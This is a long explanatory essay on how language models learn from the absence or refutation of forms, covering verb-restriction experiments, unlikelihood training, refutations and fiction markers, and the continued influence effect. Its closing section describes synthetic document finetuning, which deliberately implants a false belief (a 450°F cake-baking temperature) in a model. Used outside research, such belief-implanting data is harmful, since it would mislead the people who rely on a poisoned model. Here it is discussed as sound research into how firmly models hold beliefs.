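Training moves each score in the opposite direction. Suppose there are only three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first one comes next. The gradient is −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the first score rises by 0.5 times the step size, and the other two fall by 0.3 and 0.2 times the step size. With a step size of one, the new probabilities are about 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14. The second and third tokens have become less likely, although nobody marked them as wrong. (Real steps are much smaller, and they change the model's parameters, which then change the scores.)

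When a token doesn't appear, its score falls in proportion to the probability the model gave it. The score of a token with a probability of one in a million hardly changes, which fits Chomsky's condition that only the absence of an expected form should count. If the same context comes up many times, a token's score rises when the token appears and falls when it doesn't, and these changes balance once its probability equals its real frequency in that context. The score of a form that never occurs never rises, so it keeps falling, though more and more slowly. Hsu and colleagues argue similarly that a learner who has missed a restriction, such as the one on where English speakers can contract "is", will keep making prediction errors until they learn it.

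For "Mom laughed the baby", this works much like entrenchment. Whenever a full stop or "at" follows "laughed", the score of "the" in that position falls. "Mom made the baby laugh" competes with the error mainly one word earlier, because when "made" follows "Mom", the scores of "laughed" and all the other verbs fall. Preemption depends on recognizing that "made the baby laugh" and "laughed the baby" describe the same event. The loss contains no information about what the speaker meant, so a model would have to work this out from text alone.

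### Weights that many sentences share

If a model kept separate scores for every context, it would treat all unseen forms alike, as Pinker's overcautious child would. In fact the same parameters produce the scores in every context, so a change made for one sentence also affects others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on chatbots that refuse harmless requests, uses a formula for this from earlier work by Ren and Sutherland. If a model trains on one token after the context $x$, its log probabilities after another context $x'$ change by approximately

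$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta \, A(x')\, K(x',x)\, \big(p(\cdot \mid x) - y\big)$$

The last factor is the gradient from the three-token example, and $\eta$ is the step size. $K$ measures how much the same parameters control the scores in both contexts, and $A$ converts changes in scores into changes in log probability. If $K$ is close to zero, training on one context has little effect on the other. If $K$ is large and positive, a token that becomes more likely after $x$ tends to become more likely after $x'$ too.

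Suppose the text contains "Dad boiled the water", and training raises the score of "the" after "Dad boiled" by 0.5. If 40 percent of that change carries over to the context "Mom laughed", the score of "the" rises by 0.2 there, and the model moves slightly toward producing "Mom laughed the baby". The same kind of transfer lets a model use a new verb in patterns it has never seen that verb in, so generalization and overgeneralization have the same source. Sentences with the same verb mostly make an unseen form less likely, while sentences with similar verbs make it more likely, and the mathematics alone doesn't determine the net effect.

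To measure the balance, researchers have to test forms that the training text does not contain. *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025) criticizes an earlier method because it checks a model's predictions of a word only in contexts where the word occurs. A model that predicted "laugh" everywhere would do well on such a test.

### Verbs that resist the passive

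English speakers accept "The meeting lasted one hour" but not "One hour was lasted by the meeting". They do accept "The editor was defenestrated by the writer", although most have probably never heard "defenestrate" in the passive either. Learners have to pick up at least some of the exceptions from what they hear, because the exceptions differ between languages. Kinyarwanda speakers, for example, can use the verb for "have" in the passive, unlike English speakers.

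Leong and Linzen (2023), in *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules*, asked 84 English speakers to rate active and passive sentences with 28 verbs on a scale from 0 to 100. They called the difference between the active and passive ratings the passive drop. They then trained models with the same design as OpenAI's GPT-2 on 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child hears by the early teens, and calculated the models' passive drops from the probabilities they gave the same sentences. The models' drops had a correlation of 0.71 with people's. OpenAI's own GPT-2 models, trained on about 80 times as much text, matched people less closely, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.66.

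Across all the verbs, the ratio of active to passive sentences in the training text correlated only weakly with the models' passive drop, at 0.21, so the evidence for entrenchment is weaker than "last" alone suggests. That verb occurred 5,666 times in the active and four times in the passive. The study also could not show what caused the drop, since a verb's meaning might affect both how often people use it in the passive and how acceptable the passive is.

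A later study by the same researchers, *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2026), addressed this by training new models on altered text. It first repeated the comparison with people, with slightly different scoring, and found a correlation of 0.91 between the models' and people's average drops for each verb. A simple model that only counted sequences of up to three words reached 0.68, partly because sequences like "was lasted by" are rare. On 475 verbs that Ambridge and colleagues had tested in 2016, the correlation for the main models was only 0.42. Those ratings were noisier, but the noise doesn't account for the whole difference.

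The figure of 0.91 is also weaker evidence about Baker's paradox than it seems. The acceptable verbs in that comparison were common ones, such as "hit" and "see", which probably appeared in the passive many times in the models' training data. The difficult task is to reject "was lasted by" while accepting the passive of a verb as rare as "defenestrate", and Leong and Linzen acknowledge that they did not test this with their verbs.

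To test the effect of frequency, they made the distribution of an ordinary verb match that of one that resists the passive. "Drop" occurred in 3,279 active sentences with an object and 1,146 passive ones. They deleted a few of the actives and all but 18 of the passives, which gave "drop" the same ratio as "last", about 181 to 1. They did this for 12 pairs of verbs and trained five models on each version of the text. The gap between the models' log-probability scores for active and passive sentences always grew for the altered verb, by 2 to 4 points, and stayed the same for other verbs. But only "hit", when matched to "resemble", became as resistant as its match, so frequency matters but explains only part of the restriction. Deleting passives also removes positive evidence that "drop" has a passive, so the models may have had fewer examples to learn from without inferring anything from the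 absence of the rest.

The other manipulation concerned meaning. Pinker proposed that a verb allows the passive if its object is affected by the action, as an apple is when someone eats it. Leong and Linzen substituted passive-resistant verbs for ordinary ones in active sentences, so that "dropped it into the water" became "lasted it into the water". They added no passives, and for each sentence they added, they removed one of the verb's original active sentences. When 70 percent of a verb's active sentences with an object were replaced this way, its passive drop shrank by 2.5 points on average, compared with 0.2 for other verbs. "Cost" and "resemble" became easier to use in the passive, but "last" did not. One likely reason is that "last" mostly occurs without an object, as in "I expect it to last". The procedure didn't replace those sentences, so it changed only about 9 percent of the verb's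 uses.

Finally, Leong and Linzen added an invented verb to the text in 0 to 2,000 sentences, always in the active. The more often it appeared, the larger its passive drop became, as entrenchment predicts. Deleted passives could not have caused this effect, because the verb never appeared in the passive. The verb's meaning had a much weaker effect, and in the wrong direction. The passive drop was slightly larger when the verb described actions that strongly affect something, such as robbing a shop, than when it described states, such as bordering a park. This result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), and the two versions of the verb were tested in different sentences. The experiment with "cost" and "resemble" is therefore better evidence for an effect of meaning.

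### Preemption in fourteen models

The passive experiments tested overall frequency, without separating sentences that compete with the error from those that don't. Guo and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds in 14 models from four families, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Meta's LLaMA-2 with 70 billion. They used 120 combinations of a verb and a pattern, 80 of them with verbs of giving and telling. For each verb they compared a conventional sentence ("She donated the paintings to the museum") with an unconventional one ("She donated the museum the paintings").

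Their measure is based on surprisal, which is the loss on a word expressed in bits, so that each halving of the word's probability adds one bit. They averaged the surprisal over the words of each sentence and subtracted:

$$\Delta S = S(\text{unconventional}) - S(\text{conventional})$$

In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, this gap was 2.41 bits per word for giving and telling verbs that strongly favor one pattern, 1.12 for those that favor it weakly, and 0.33 for those that allow both freely. Across the 80 verbs, the gap correlated at 0.79 with people's preferences between the two patterns. In Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data at different sizes, the correlation rose from 0.52 at 160 million parameters to 0.78 at 12 billion.

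These results show that models learn much the same verb preferences as people, and that larger models learn them better, but not how they learn them. To investigate this, Guo and colleagues gave each verb two scores. The preemption score was the number of times the verb appeared in the conventional pattern, as a share of its uses in either pattern. The entrenchment score was the logarithm of the verb's total frequency. With each score adjusted for the other, preemption correlated with the models' gaps at 0.72 and entrenchment at 0.24. The corresponding correlations with people's judgments were 0.58 and 0.12.

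The comparison favors the preemption score because that score also reflects positive evidence. It is low for "give" because people do say "gave the library the books", whereas the entrenchment score doesn't measure whether anyone uses that pattern. A learner that only accepted the forms it had heard would therefore agree better with the preemption score, even if hearing one form never counted as evidence against another.

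Guo and colleagues also matched 20 verbs that have one dominant alternative with 20 equally common verbs that don't. In the smaller LLaMA-2 model, the gap was 2.36 bits for verbs with a dominant alternative and 0.91 bits for the others. This difference is consistent with preemption, but a dominant alternative is also easy to predict, which alone would widen the gap.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers finetuned the smallest GPT-2 on 5,000 sentences per condition. Ten of the verbs had a moderate preference for the conventional pattern, and another ten were controls.

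| Change in the finetuning sentences | Change in the gap (bits per word) |
|---|---|
| Conventional pattern three times as frequent | +0.73 |
| Both patterns equally frequent | −0.43 |
| Unconventional pattern three times as frequent | −0.29 |
| Control verbs, balanced patterns | +0.03 |

Guo and colleagues emphasize that adding conventional sentences had a larger effect than adding unconventional ones. They take this as a sign that established forms inhibit competing forms. They also concede that the model may have already favored the conventional pattern after pretraining, in which case finetuning on conventional sentences strengthened an existing preference that finetuning on unconventional ones had to reverse. Because the model had already learned its preferences, the experiment can't show how it acquired them.

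### Removing the competing sentences

Wang and colleagues trained their models from scratch on versions of the CHILDES conversations. For "laugh", they removed all 99 sentences like "Mom made the baby laugh" from one version, and 99 other uses of the verb, such as "He is laughing", from the other. Both versions contained "laugh" equally often and differed only in how many of those uses were preempting. The researchers did the same for "go", "cry", "sleep", "sneeze" and "smile", with five training runs for each version. They reduced all words to their basic forms so that the models could combine what they learned about "laugh" and "laughed".

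The first test showed that a model trained on the full text had learned the restriction. The model assigned a lower probability to sentences like "Tommy laugh Mary" than to sentences like "Tommy make Mary laugh". The preference was reversed for "hit", and verbs like "break", which allow both patterns, fell in between.

If models learned by preemption, removing sentences like "made the baby laugh" from the training data should make sentences like "Tommy laugh Mary" easier to predict. For most of the six verbs, such sentences became harder to predict. Wang and colleagues conclude that the supposed competitor serves as indirect *positive* evidence. Verbs like "boil" and "melt" occur in both patterns, as in "boiled the water" and "got the water to boil". Shared weights let a model transfer what it learns between similar contexts, so it can learn from these verbs that a verb found in one pattern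 is likely to appear in the other.

The design supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. Each model's training data lacked either the preempting sentences, such as "made the baby laugh", or an equal number of other uses, such as "He is laughing". The comparison shows that the other uses do more to suppress "Tommy laugh Mary" than the preempting sentences do, which could be true even if both suppress it. This difference would make sense given the training loss, because "He is laughing" puts the verb right after its subject, as the test sentence does, and shows that no object follows. On that reading, the result favors something like entrenchment and leaves open whether a preempting sentence raises the probability of the error or only fails to lower it much.

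In a second test, Wang and colleagues measured the loss on both kinds of test sentence just before and just after each training batch that contained a preempting use of the verb. If preemption occurs, the loss on "Tommy make Mary laugh" should fall while the loss on "Tommy laugh Mary" rises. Instead, the two losses mostly moved together. This agrees with their explanation, but only a handful of the 8,192 tokens in a batch belong to the preempting sentence. The rest could easily move both losses in the same direction, since the two test sentences share most of their words.

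When the researchers instead removed the pattern for every verb, 7,452 sentences in all, the errors were slightly easier for the models to predict than for models that had lost the same number of other sentences. The effect was weak, but preemption predicts it. It mostly remained, except for "laugh", when Wang and colleagues removed only the 4,675 sentences with intransitive verbs and kept those with "boil" and similar verbs. This suggests that the effect did not appear only because the models could no longer learn the link between "boiled the water" and "got the water to boil". The models may have learned from many verbs together that verbs of this kind take "make", even if they did not learn this from any single verb's sentences. Children might do the same, but most experiments on preemption have looked for an effect of each verb's own sentences.

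The results for single verbs also come from small changes to the text. For "smile", the two versions differed by only 15 sentences on each side. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary word forms and words split into pieces, the effects for "smile" and "sneeze" turned positive. The broad pattern held, but the result for any single verb is weak evidence.

### Two ways to measure an error

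Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things. Guo and colleagues used the gap between the wrong form and the right one, while Wang and colleagues used the loss on the wrong form alone. Suppose extra training lowers the surprisal of the wrong sentence from 10 bits per word to 9.5, and that of the right sentence from 8 to 7. The gap grows from 2 bits to 2.5, which looks like learning to avoid the error. But the wrong sentence has become easier to predict, and the gap has grown only because the right sentence's surprisal fell more.

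This is a serious problem for the finetuning experiment. Training on more sentences like "donated the paintings to the museum" makes them easier to predict, which widens the gap even if "donated the museum the paintings" becomes no harder to predict. Wang and colleagues recalculated their own results with the gap measure and found apparent preemption for "go", "laugh" and "sneeze". The effect came entirely from lower loss on the right form, since the loss on the wrong form had also fallen, and preemption would have raised it.

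The loss on the wrong form alone is an imperfect measure because it also depends on how familiar the words are. In Leong and Linzen's experiment with the invented verb, the models were learning the word as they saw it more often, so both active and passive sentences became more probable. The active sentences gained more, so the gap grew. The loss on the passive alone would misleadingly suggest that the models became more tolerant of the passive as they saw the verb more often in the active. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the verb's frequency the same in both versions of the text, but they average the loss over every word in "Tommy laugh Mary", including "Tommy" and "laugh", which are acceptable until "Mary" appears. The loss on "Mary" alone would measure the error more directly.

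Which measure is better depends on the question. A speaker with a message to express will stop saying "laughed the baby" once the habit of saying "made the baby laugh" is stronger, and the gap measures this well enough. But people also judge "Mom laughed the baby" to be wrong when they hear it by itself, and Baker's paradox is about how they come to know that. Wang and colleagues' approach is sounder for this question, and it gives little support to preemption by single verbs. The larger models that Guo and colleagues tested might still learn that way. Testing this would require retraining such a model without the competing sentences, because it could have acquired its existing preferences in several ways.

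### Training on explicit negative examples

Developers can also tell a model directly that a token is wrong. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced a method for this because language models of the time kept repeating themselves. When their model always chose the most probable next token, 43 percent of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5 percent in human text. They added a penalty for each token $c$ on a list of unwanted tokens:

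$$L_{\text{unlikelihood}} = -\log\big(1 - p_c\big)$$

The penalty is close to zero when the unwanted token is improbable and grows without limit as its probability approaches one.

In the three-token example, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, suppose that the first token comes next and the second is on the list of unwanted tokens. If the penalty has the same weight as the ordinary loss, the scores change by +0.71, −0.60 and −0.11 times the step size, where ordinary training would give +0.50, −0.30 and −0.20. The unwanted token's score falls twice as fast as in ordinary training, and the third token's score falls less. If the unwanted token had a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, the third token's score would rise by 0.1 times the step size, although nothing in the text supports it, because the penalty pushes up every token that isn't on the list, whether or not it is the right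 one. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) criticizes the method for raising irrelevant tokens in this way.

In the simplest version, the list contains every earlier word in the passage except the one that comes next. The list follows from a rule, so no person has to judge which words are wrong. In another version, the model writes a continuation and is penalized for the sequences it repeats. This is direct negative evidence because it responds to the model's own errors. Fewer than 1,500 updates were enough to reduce repetition substantially.

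Noji and Takamura (2020), in *An Analysis of the Utility of Explicit Negative Examples*, applied the idea to grammar. They trained LSTMs, an older kind of language model that reads a sentence word by word, on 80 million tokens of Wikipedia. From a sentence beginning "An industrial park with several companies is located", a program made a negative example by changing "is" to "are". They tried several penalties. The best was a margin loss, which applies until the right word's log probability exceeds the wrong word's by a fixed amount:

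$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - (\log p_{\text{right}} - \log p_{\text{wrong}})\big)$$

With $\delta = 10$, the right word has to be about 22,000 times as probable as the wrong one before the penalty disappears. The researchers then tested the models on minimal pairs.

| What separates the subject from its verb | Ordinary training | With unlikelihood | With margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.1% | 99.7% | 100% |
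| A clause such as "that like the chef" | 91.5% | 97.1% | 99.8% |
| A clause such as "that the chef likes" | 84.5% | 88.7% | 93.7% |
| A long first verb phrase, as in "like to watch television shows and are" | 82.2% | 90.0% | 99.0% |

The margin loss hardly affected how well the models predicted ordinary text. Unlikelihood training helped less, and it worked only when Noji and Takamura multiplied the penalty by 1,000. Both methods target the tested errors directly, so some improvement was to be expected, but the learning also carried over to other words. Most scores stayed high when the researchers left out the negative examples for all 13 verbs in the test. Accuracy on the long verb phrases fell to 90.8 percent, but nearly all of the drop came from sentences with "like", which is usually a preposition in Wikipedia. The models had learned something about agreement in general, so negative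 examples need not cover every word.

Even with the margin loss, the models were not reliable on clauses such as "that the chef likes". Adding hundreds of thousands of sentences with such clauses helped, but accuracy remained lower than on the easier kind of clause. Noji and Takamura suspect that LSTMs are limited in how they keep track of the subject, and that more evidence, positive or negative, would not remove this limit.

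They call their examples direct negative evidence, but the examples aren't responses to anything the models produced. The examples are closer to the negative examples that Gold's informant gives. A program can generate such examples for agreement because a simple rule turns a correct verb into an incorrect one. No such rule would produce "donated the museum a painting" without also producing "told the museum a story", which is grammatical, so someone would need to know the exceptions first.

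Unlikelihood training spread to tasks where the wrong outputs are easier to identify. *Unlikelihood Tuning on Negative Samples Amazingly Improves Zero-Shot Translation* (2023) used it to stop translation models from answering in the wrong language. The paper also lists earlier uses, including making chatbots more consistent and teaching the language model BERT to handle negation.

Developers now also use negative examples in direct preference optimization, a finetuning method that raises the probability of a preferred answer and lowers that of a rejected one. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a side effect of lowering an answer's probability, called the squeezing effect. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and a training step of size one lowers the log probability of the third. The tokens' scores change by +0.90, +0.09 and −0.99, and their new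 probabilities are about 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The second token loses more than half its probability, although the evidence was only against the third, and the first token, already the most likely, gains what the other two lose. Unlikelihood training avoids much of this because it changes the scores less as the unwanted token becomes less likely. Repeated many times, steps like the one in the example make a model's output less varied, and they can also change its answers to other questions because those answers depend on the same weights.

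## Whether a refutation counts as negative evidence about a claim

The negative examples in unlikelihood training come from a program or a developer. People supply something similar in ordinary text when they write fact-checks and corrections or print "a novel" on the cover of an invented story. A model trained on enough such text might learn which claims are false, much as a child might learn from "We don't say that".

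### An argument in four premises

The argument by analogy has four premises:

1. Training text contains refutations and fiction markers.
2. A model can interpret them.
3. The interpretation affects what the model stores from the passage.
4. What the model stores affects what it later asserts.

Each premise needs a different kind of evidence. For the first, researchers have to count how many statements of a false claim have a refutation nearby and how many stand alone. For the second, they have to give a model a claim and its marker together and then ask it questions. For the third, they have to train models on the same claim with and without the marker. For the fourth, they have to ask about the claim in a new setting where the marker is missing.

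*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the second premise. The researchers took 3,462 facts and expressed a false alternative to each in 19 ways, from "The capital of France is London" to "My brother believes the capital of France is London". They then asked models that could already answer correctly whether Paris was the capital and whether London was. On average, reports of someone's belief, counterfactuals and claims with "might" persuaded the models less than other wordings. Appeals to authority and commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" persuaded them more. Sarcasm ("Oh sure, everyone knows London is the capital of France") belonged to neither group, although a human reader would take it as a denial.

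So models respond sensibly to some markers and less clearly to others. But none of the 19 wordings is an outright denial of the claim, and the sentence was in the models' input when they answered. The third premise is about what models retain after training, when the sentence is no longer in their input.

That premise is doubtful. During pretraining, the training program adjusts the model's parameters without checking whether the model believes the passage. The model's interpretation can matter only because the size and direction of each adjustment depend on what the model has computed from the preceding text. An adjustment after "It is a myth that" may therefore differ from one after "Scientists have found that", but only experiments can show by how much.

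### Counterparts in text

Each kind of negative evidence in the debate about children has a rough counterpart in text.

| Evidence for a child | Counterpart in text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit correction | Fact-check | "People say the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. This is false." |
| Recast | Plain restatement of the truth | "No building is visible to the naked eye from the Moon." |
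| Preemption | True answer where a false one would fit | "The capital of Australia is Canberra" |
| Absence | Silence | No astronaut's memoir describes seeing the wall from the Moon |

A recast teaches by contrast, because it immediately follows the child's error. A plain restatement of the truth, with no error beside it, is just more positive evidence. Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, show that this difference matters to human readers. They combined 76 studies that compared refutations, which also gave the correct information, with texts on the same subjects that did not refute anything. People who read the refutations ended up with more accurate beliefs, by 0.37 standard deviations, and fewer inaccurate ones, by 0.38, although only ten studies measured inaccurate beliefs.

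Preemption carries over best because it needs no label. Each time "Canberra" follows "The capital of Australia is" in training, its score rises and the score of "Sydney" falls. This works when the true and false answers can fill the same place in a sentence. It works less well for a claim such as "The MMR vaccine causes autism", which has no single true alternative. Some alternatives also don't exclude the original. "Canberra is in Australia" doesn't count against "Canberra is in the southern hemisphere", just as "turned on the light" doesn't count against "turned the light on".

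### Where the analogy fails

Because a refutation corrects someone else's error, the model may never have produced or seen the claim before. This makes the refutation what Morgan and colleagues call cautionary evidence, which children almost never get about grammar. (They do get direct negative evidence about claims, since Brown and Hanlon found that parents' approval depends on whether what the child says is true.) Refutations mostly cover falsehoods that people believe, since fact-checkers have little reason to deny the others. Danielson and colleagues note that a refutation assumes a reader who already believes the false claim. A learner who doesn't may first encounter the claim in the refutation.

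The second difference is that a refutation repeats what it denies. A parent can correct "mouses" by saying "mice", but a fact-checker has to state the myth. In people, repetition alone makes a statement seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect at 0.37 standard deviations across 182 studies. When the first presentation came with a sign that the statement was false, repetition on average had the opposite effect (−0.18). The kind of sign seemed to matter, since telling people after a delay that a statement was false produced a large reversal (−1.12), while a bare label such as "false" left an effect of about zero (0.04). These two figures come from only seven and five results respectively, so the ranking may not hold, but they suggest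 that a refutation can more than cancel the effect of repeating the claim.

Repeating a claim has a more definite effect in pretraining. Suppose a page says "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon. This is false." A model that reads from left to right predicts each word of the claim before it reaches "This is false", so the loss on those words is the same as it would be on a page that endorsed the myth. If the claim has a probability of 1 in 1,000 in that context, its words add 6.9 to the total loss. If "This is false" has a probability of 1 in 20 after the claim, those words add another 3.0. Training lowers both losses, so the claim becomes more probable in such contexts even though the page calls it false.

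The label can still influence what the model learns about the claim. To predict "false", the model has to use what it has computed from the claim's words, and training adjusts those computations too. The model may come to represent the claim as one that people deny, and it may use that representation elsewhere. This is the most plausible way the third premise could be true. Another is that when a marker such as "Myth:" comes before the claim, the model can learn to predict the claim mainly after such markers.

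The two kinds of learning also have different goals. A child who has learned English has almost no use for "Don't giggle me", so negative evidence about a sentence like this should lower its probability nearly everywhere. A model that has learned the truth about the Great Wall must still be able to state the myth, for example when a user asks what people get wrong about it. Negative evidence about a claim should therefore lower the claim's probability only where the model would be asserting it.

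### Five hard cases

A "myth versus fact" page seems the easiest case, since it puts the marker before the claim and the truth beside it. This format also seems to work for people. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* reports that corrections showing both the false and the true headline reduced false beliefs most durably, largely because people later recognized that they had seen a correction. Layout may matter less than this suggests, though, since *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) found little difference between formats across four experiments. For a model, layout can matter because a program that converts the page to plain text may drop the red cross or separate column that marks the myths, leaving a list of unmarked falsehoods.

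A journal usually publishes a retraction notice separately from the article it withdraws, so a model may train on the two at widely separated times. The notice gives the article's title but may not repeat its claims or state that they are false, since journals retract articles for plagiarism as well as for errors. The notice removes a reason to believe the claims. To use it, a learner would have to connect it to the article and to everything that cites the article.

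The wording of satire often doesn't mark it as satire. Readers recognize it from the name of the publication or because the story is absurd, but they can see the absurdity only if they already know roughly what is true. Satire therefore can't teach a learner that a claim is false unless the learner could nearly have worked that out without it.

A sentence that accurately reports a lie is true even though the claim it reports is false. If a newspaper writes "The minister told parliament that no money was missing", a good learner should remember that the minister said this without concluding that no money was missing. The verb "told" doesn't show whether the claim is true, because newspapers use it for honest statements too, and the sentence that exposes the lie may come many paragraphs later or in another newspaper.

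A novel set in a real city is clearly labeled as fiction, but the label applies to the whole book and doesn't show which parts are invented. Sherlock Holmes is invented, but Baker Street, Paddington Station and the Thames are real. A learner that ignored everything in the stories would lose a good deal of accurate information about Victorian London, while one that believed everything would conclude that Holmes was a real person.

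### Three imaginary corpora

A thought experiment with three bodies of text can separate the information in a label, such as "This is false", from the label's other effects. All three texts state the same 2,000 claims, half of them false. The first contains no refutations. In the second, "This is false" follows every false claim and no true one. The third has the same number of labels, but they follow claims picked at random, 500 true and 500 false.

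In the first corpus, nothing next to a claim indicates whether it is true, so the model would have to rely on how well the claims fit together. In the second, the model can predict the labels by memorizing which claims have them, but to label a new claim it would need to find something that false claims have in common. In the third, the model can memorize the labels just as well, but it can't predict the label of a new claim with better than even odds.

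The second and third corpora contain the same words, so comparing them shows what the information in the labels contributes. The 500 true claims with false labels are especially useful. If a model trained on the third corpus denies them, it has accepted each label as correct. If it treats them like the other true claims, either it has learned that the labels are uninformative or labels never affect what it asserts. Its behavior after training on the second corpus would show which explanation is right.

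To build the first corpus from real text, researchers could delete either the words "This is false" or the whole passage. Deleting only the words turns a refutation into an endorsement, so the refutation could look helpful by comparison. If researchers delete the whole passage, they also remove the claim, and the model might never learn a myth that appears mainly in pages debunking it. In that comparison, the refutation could look harmful.

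Real text lies between the second corpus and the third. Suppose that writers attach a denial to 30 percent of false statements and to 3 percent of true ones. A denial then multiplies the odds that a statement is false by ten, while the absence of a denial multiplies them by only about 0.72 (0.70/0.97). These signals are much stronger than the parental repetitions in Marcus's problem, where a child might need hundreds of trials. For refutations, the main question is whether training uses the signal.

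### The continued influence effect

Adults understand "This is false", so studies of adults can test whether understanding a refutation is enough to stop people from relying on the refuted claim. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the usual experiment, in which people read 10 to 15 short statements about an unfolding event such as a warehouse fire. An early statement suggests a cause, and a later one withdraws it. When people answer questions about the event, they often still rely on the withdrawn cause, even if they remember the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

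On average, misinformation has only a small effect after a correction. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of −0.05, just enough to show that corrections don't entirely remove its effect.

In a 2023 review of misinformation about science, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín reached the more pessimistic conclusion that attempts to debunk it were unsuccessful on average. After some corrections to the data, the average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, not reliably different from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this figure mixed two measurements. Suppose people rate a false claim at 20 out of 100 if they have never read it, at 60 after reading it, and at 40 after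 also reading a correction. The correction has lowered belief by 20 points, and 20 points of the misinformation's effect remain. Chan and Albarracín counted the reduction as positive and the remaining effect as negative, so a correction that removed half of the misinformation's effect would average out at zero.

Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to telling a dieter who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five that the diet had no effect. He separated the two measurements and found a correction effect of 0.48 and a persistence effect of −0.39. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, say that they never claimed corrections had no effect, and that they combined the measurements because only 28 percent of the experiments provided both. They estimate the correction effect at 0.39. Simmons advises against citing any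 of these averages because the studies differ so much, but both sides' calculations support the conclusion that corrections partly work.

A study testing whether a refutation counts as negative evidence needs three versions of a model: one that never saw the claim, one that saw it stated as fact, and one that saw it refuted. If the study compares only the last two, the refutation could appear to work even if it made the model believe a claim it would otherwise never have believed.

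Continued influence has two main explanations. One is that people store both the claim and the correction, but the claim comes to mind more easily. The other is that they build a mental model of the event around the claim and never fully revise it. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) tested these explanations with 435 people who read about the shutdown of a waterworks. The cause first given for the shutdown came from either a journalist or a less credible blogger, and so did its retraction. Some readers learned who the source was just before each statement, and others only afterward.

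When readers knew the source in advance, a credible source for the claim strengthened its continued influence and a credible source for the retraction weakened it, by similar amounts (standardized effects of 0.35 and −0.32). When they learned the source afterward, the credibility of either source made no detectable difference (0.03 and −0.05), although they learned it well before they answered the questions. This favors the second explanation, in which the damage happens during reading. It also gives some reason to expect a marker before a claim to have more effect than one after it. But order can't be all that matters for people, since a retraction always comes after the claim and still has some effect.

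Correcting a claim may also leave in place what people have inferred from it. The dissertation *As a matter of fact, facts don't always matter* found that factual beliefs are fairly easy to correct, while wider judgments, such as what kind of person someone is, tend to persist. *Did he or didn't he?* tested whether corrected information continued to influence impressions of a person, and found a small effect in one experiment and none in the other two. Even so, a test of whether a model has rejected a claim should include questions about what would follow from the claim.

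### False facts from stories

Readers of fiction are in a similar position, since they know from the start that the story is invented. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, gave people short stories that contained information about the real world, and then a general knowledge test. The readers used information from the stories in their answers, including the errors.

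This happens even when people know the facts. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio and colleagues (2013) first asked people general knowledge questions, such as which ocean is the largest. Two weeks later, according to *More than true or false*, the same people read stories that contained plausible mistakes about these facts, then answered the questions again. They repeated errors from the stories even on questions they had earlier answered correctly with the highest confidence. The stories misled them as much about facts they had known as about facts they hadn't.

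Readers have some reason to believe what a story says about oceans and capital cities, because most of it is true. Marsh and Yang (2017) make the related point that, in conversation, assuming speakers are truthful takes less effort than checking every claim. Labeling a story as fiction may also affect how people read it less than one would expect. Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017) told 1,742 people that a story was based on either true or fictional events and found no difference in how they read it, though the study, *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, examined reading behavior and not what people later believed.

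Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, tried to make readers more alert to errors in stories. Warning them that the stories contained errors did not help, and neither did giving them easier stories, which should have left more attention for spotting mistakes. Readers relied less on the errors when they had to press a key each time they noticed one, but they still repeated about 5 percent of the errors they had noticed, according to Dreyer's (2013) summary of the experiments. The readers could recognize the mistakes but rarely checked for them unless they were repeatedly reminded to, and pretraining includes no such reminder.

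## What models learn from text that labels or corrects a falsehood

To find out what a model learns from a refutation, researchers have to control all of the model's training text about the refuted claim. This is hardly possible in pretraining, because nobody can find every mention of a subject in trillions of tokens, and retraining a large model costs too much. Most of the evidence therefore comes from finetuning an already trained model on new documents about a claim the researchers choose.

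### Synthetic document finetuning

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied how firmly a model can hold a false claim. Their main method, synthetic document finetuning, starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), the description might explain how the extra heat affects the crust. A language model then lists kinds of document that could mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, proposes specific documents of each kind, writes them, and revises them once. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and costs roughly $80 per claim.

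The researchers mix these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and finetune a model on all of them, with the same loss as in pretraining. They leave the model's original parameters fixed and train a much smaller set of added ones, a common technique called LoRA. Each synthetic document begins with a meaningless tag, which the model is given but not trained to predict. The tag and the web pages make the model less likely to bring up cake temperatures in unrelated conversations.

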